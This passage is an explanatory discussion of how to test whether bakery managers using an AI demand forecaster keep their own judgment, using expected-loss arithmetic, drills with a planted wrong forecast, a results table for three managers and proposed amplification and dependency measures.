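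To test whether goals matter, the owner runs 20 drills in which the AI forecasts a 40 per cent chance of high demand. Leftover bread costs £60, and so does running out. The expected loss is 0.4 × £60 = £24 with a small batch and 0.6 × £60 = £36 with a large one, so the small batch is better. The owner then says that running out costs £180, because regular customers have started to leave. This raises the expected loss to £72 with a small batch and leaves it at £36 with a large one, so the large batch is now better even though the forecast hasn't changed.

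In another 20 drills, the AI gives a 90 per cent chance of high demand on a day when the manager's diary shows the street will be closed. A year later, the managers work 100 evenings without the AI.

| Measure | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the AI available, out of 100 | 86 | 80 | 70 |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 20 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Kept their choice when they were right and the AI was wrong | 10 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
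| Changed the batch when the goal changed | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Followed the deliberately wrong forecast | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Right without the AI a year later, out of 100 | 71 | 61 | 70 |

The AI has raised Ben's accuracy score from 70 to 80, but his decisions hardly respond to what the owner wants, and he has become worse at the job without the AI. An owner who looked only at accuracy would miss both problems. Carla keeps her independence but gains nothing from the forecasts, so only Anna gets better results while still making her own decisions.

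Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measures of the same difference:

amplification index = (result together − better result alone) / better result alone

dependency ratio = AI's result alone / result together

drift rate = change in the person's unaided result / time

The amplification index is 0.075 for Anna, 0 for Ben and −0.125 for Carla. Anna's unaided score rises by about 0.08 points a month, and Ben's falls by 0.75. These two measures separate the managers well, but the dependency ratio does not. It is 0.93 for Anna and 1.00 for Ben, and Di Santi and Florida's rough guide puts both in the range where AI dominates. The ratio compares results and doesn't record who decided, so anyone who works with a strong AI tends to have a high one. None of the measures shows whether a decision follows the person's goals.

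Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation. In its basic version, people and AI together never outperformed the better of the two alone. They outperformed it only after the researchers added a term that let human skill contribute to the joint result, so the gain comes from an assumption rather than from data on people.

Testing people with a wrong forecast is fair only if they have some way to detect the error. Someone who follows a normally reliable AI without any sign of trouble isn't showing poor judgment. The tests are best run as drills, because a planted error in a live system could do real harm. People who expect planted errors may check more carefully than usual, which would make their results better than their normal performance but could also be a reason to keep planting errors.

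How much each test matters depends partly on how good the AI is. If it were right on 98 evenings out of 100, Anna would probably do harm by overruling it. Ben could then leave all the prediction to the AI and still be in control, as long as he told it about the new cost of running out and the decision changed. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's argument requires only this. Losing the skill of predicting demand would matter mainly if the AI failed. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point about calculators, which weaken people's mental arithmetic but are reliable enough for this to do little harm. They are more concerned about language models, which are less reliable and may weaken critical thinking in general.

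Another test, based on Ji's argument, would be to change the options. All three managers choose between a small and a large batch because the screen offers only those. Baking a small batch in the morning and another at noon might be better than either. The owner could add this option for some evenings and see whether the managers choose it, then remove it and see whether anyone asks for it. If they choose it only when it is on the screen, whoever designs the screen is making part of their decision.
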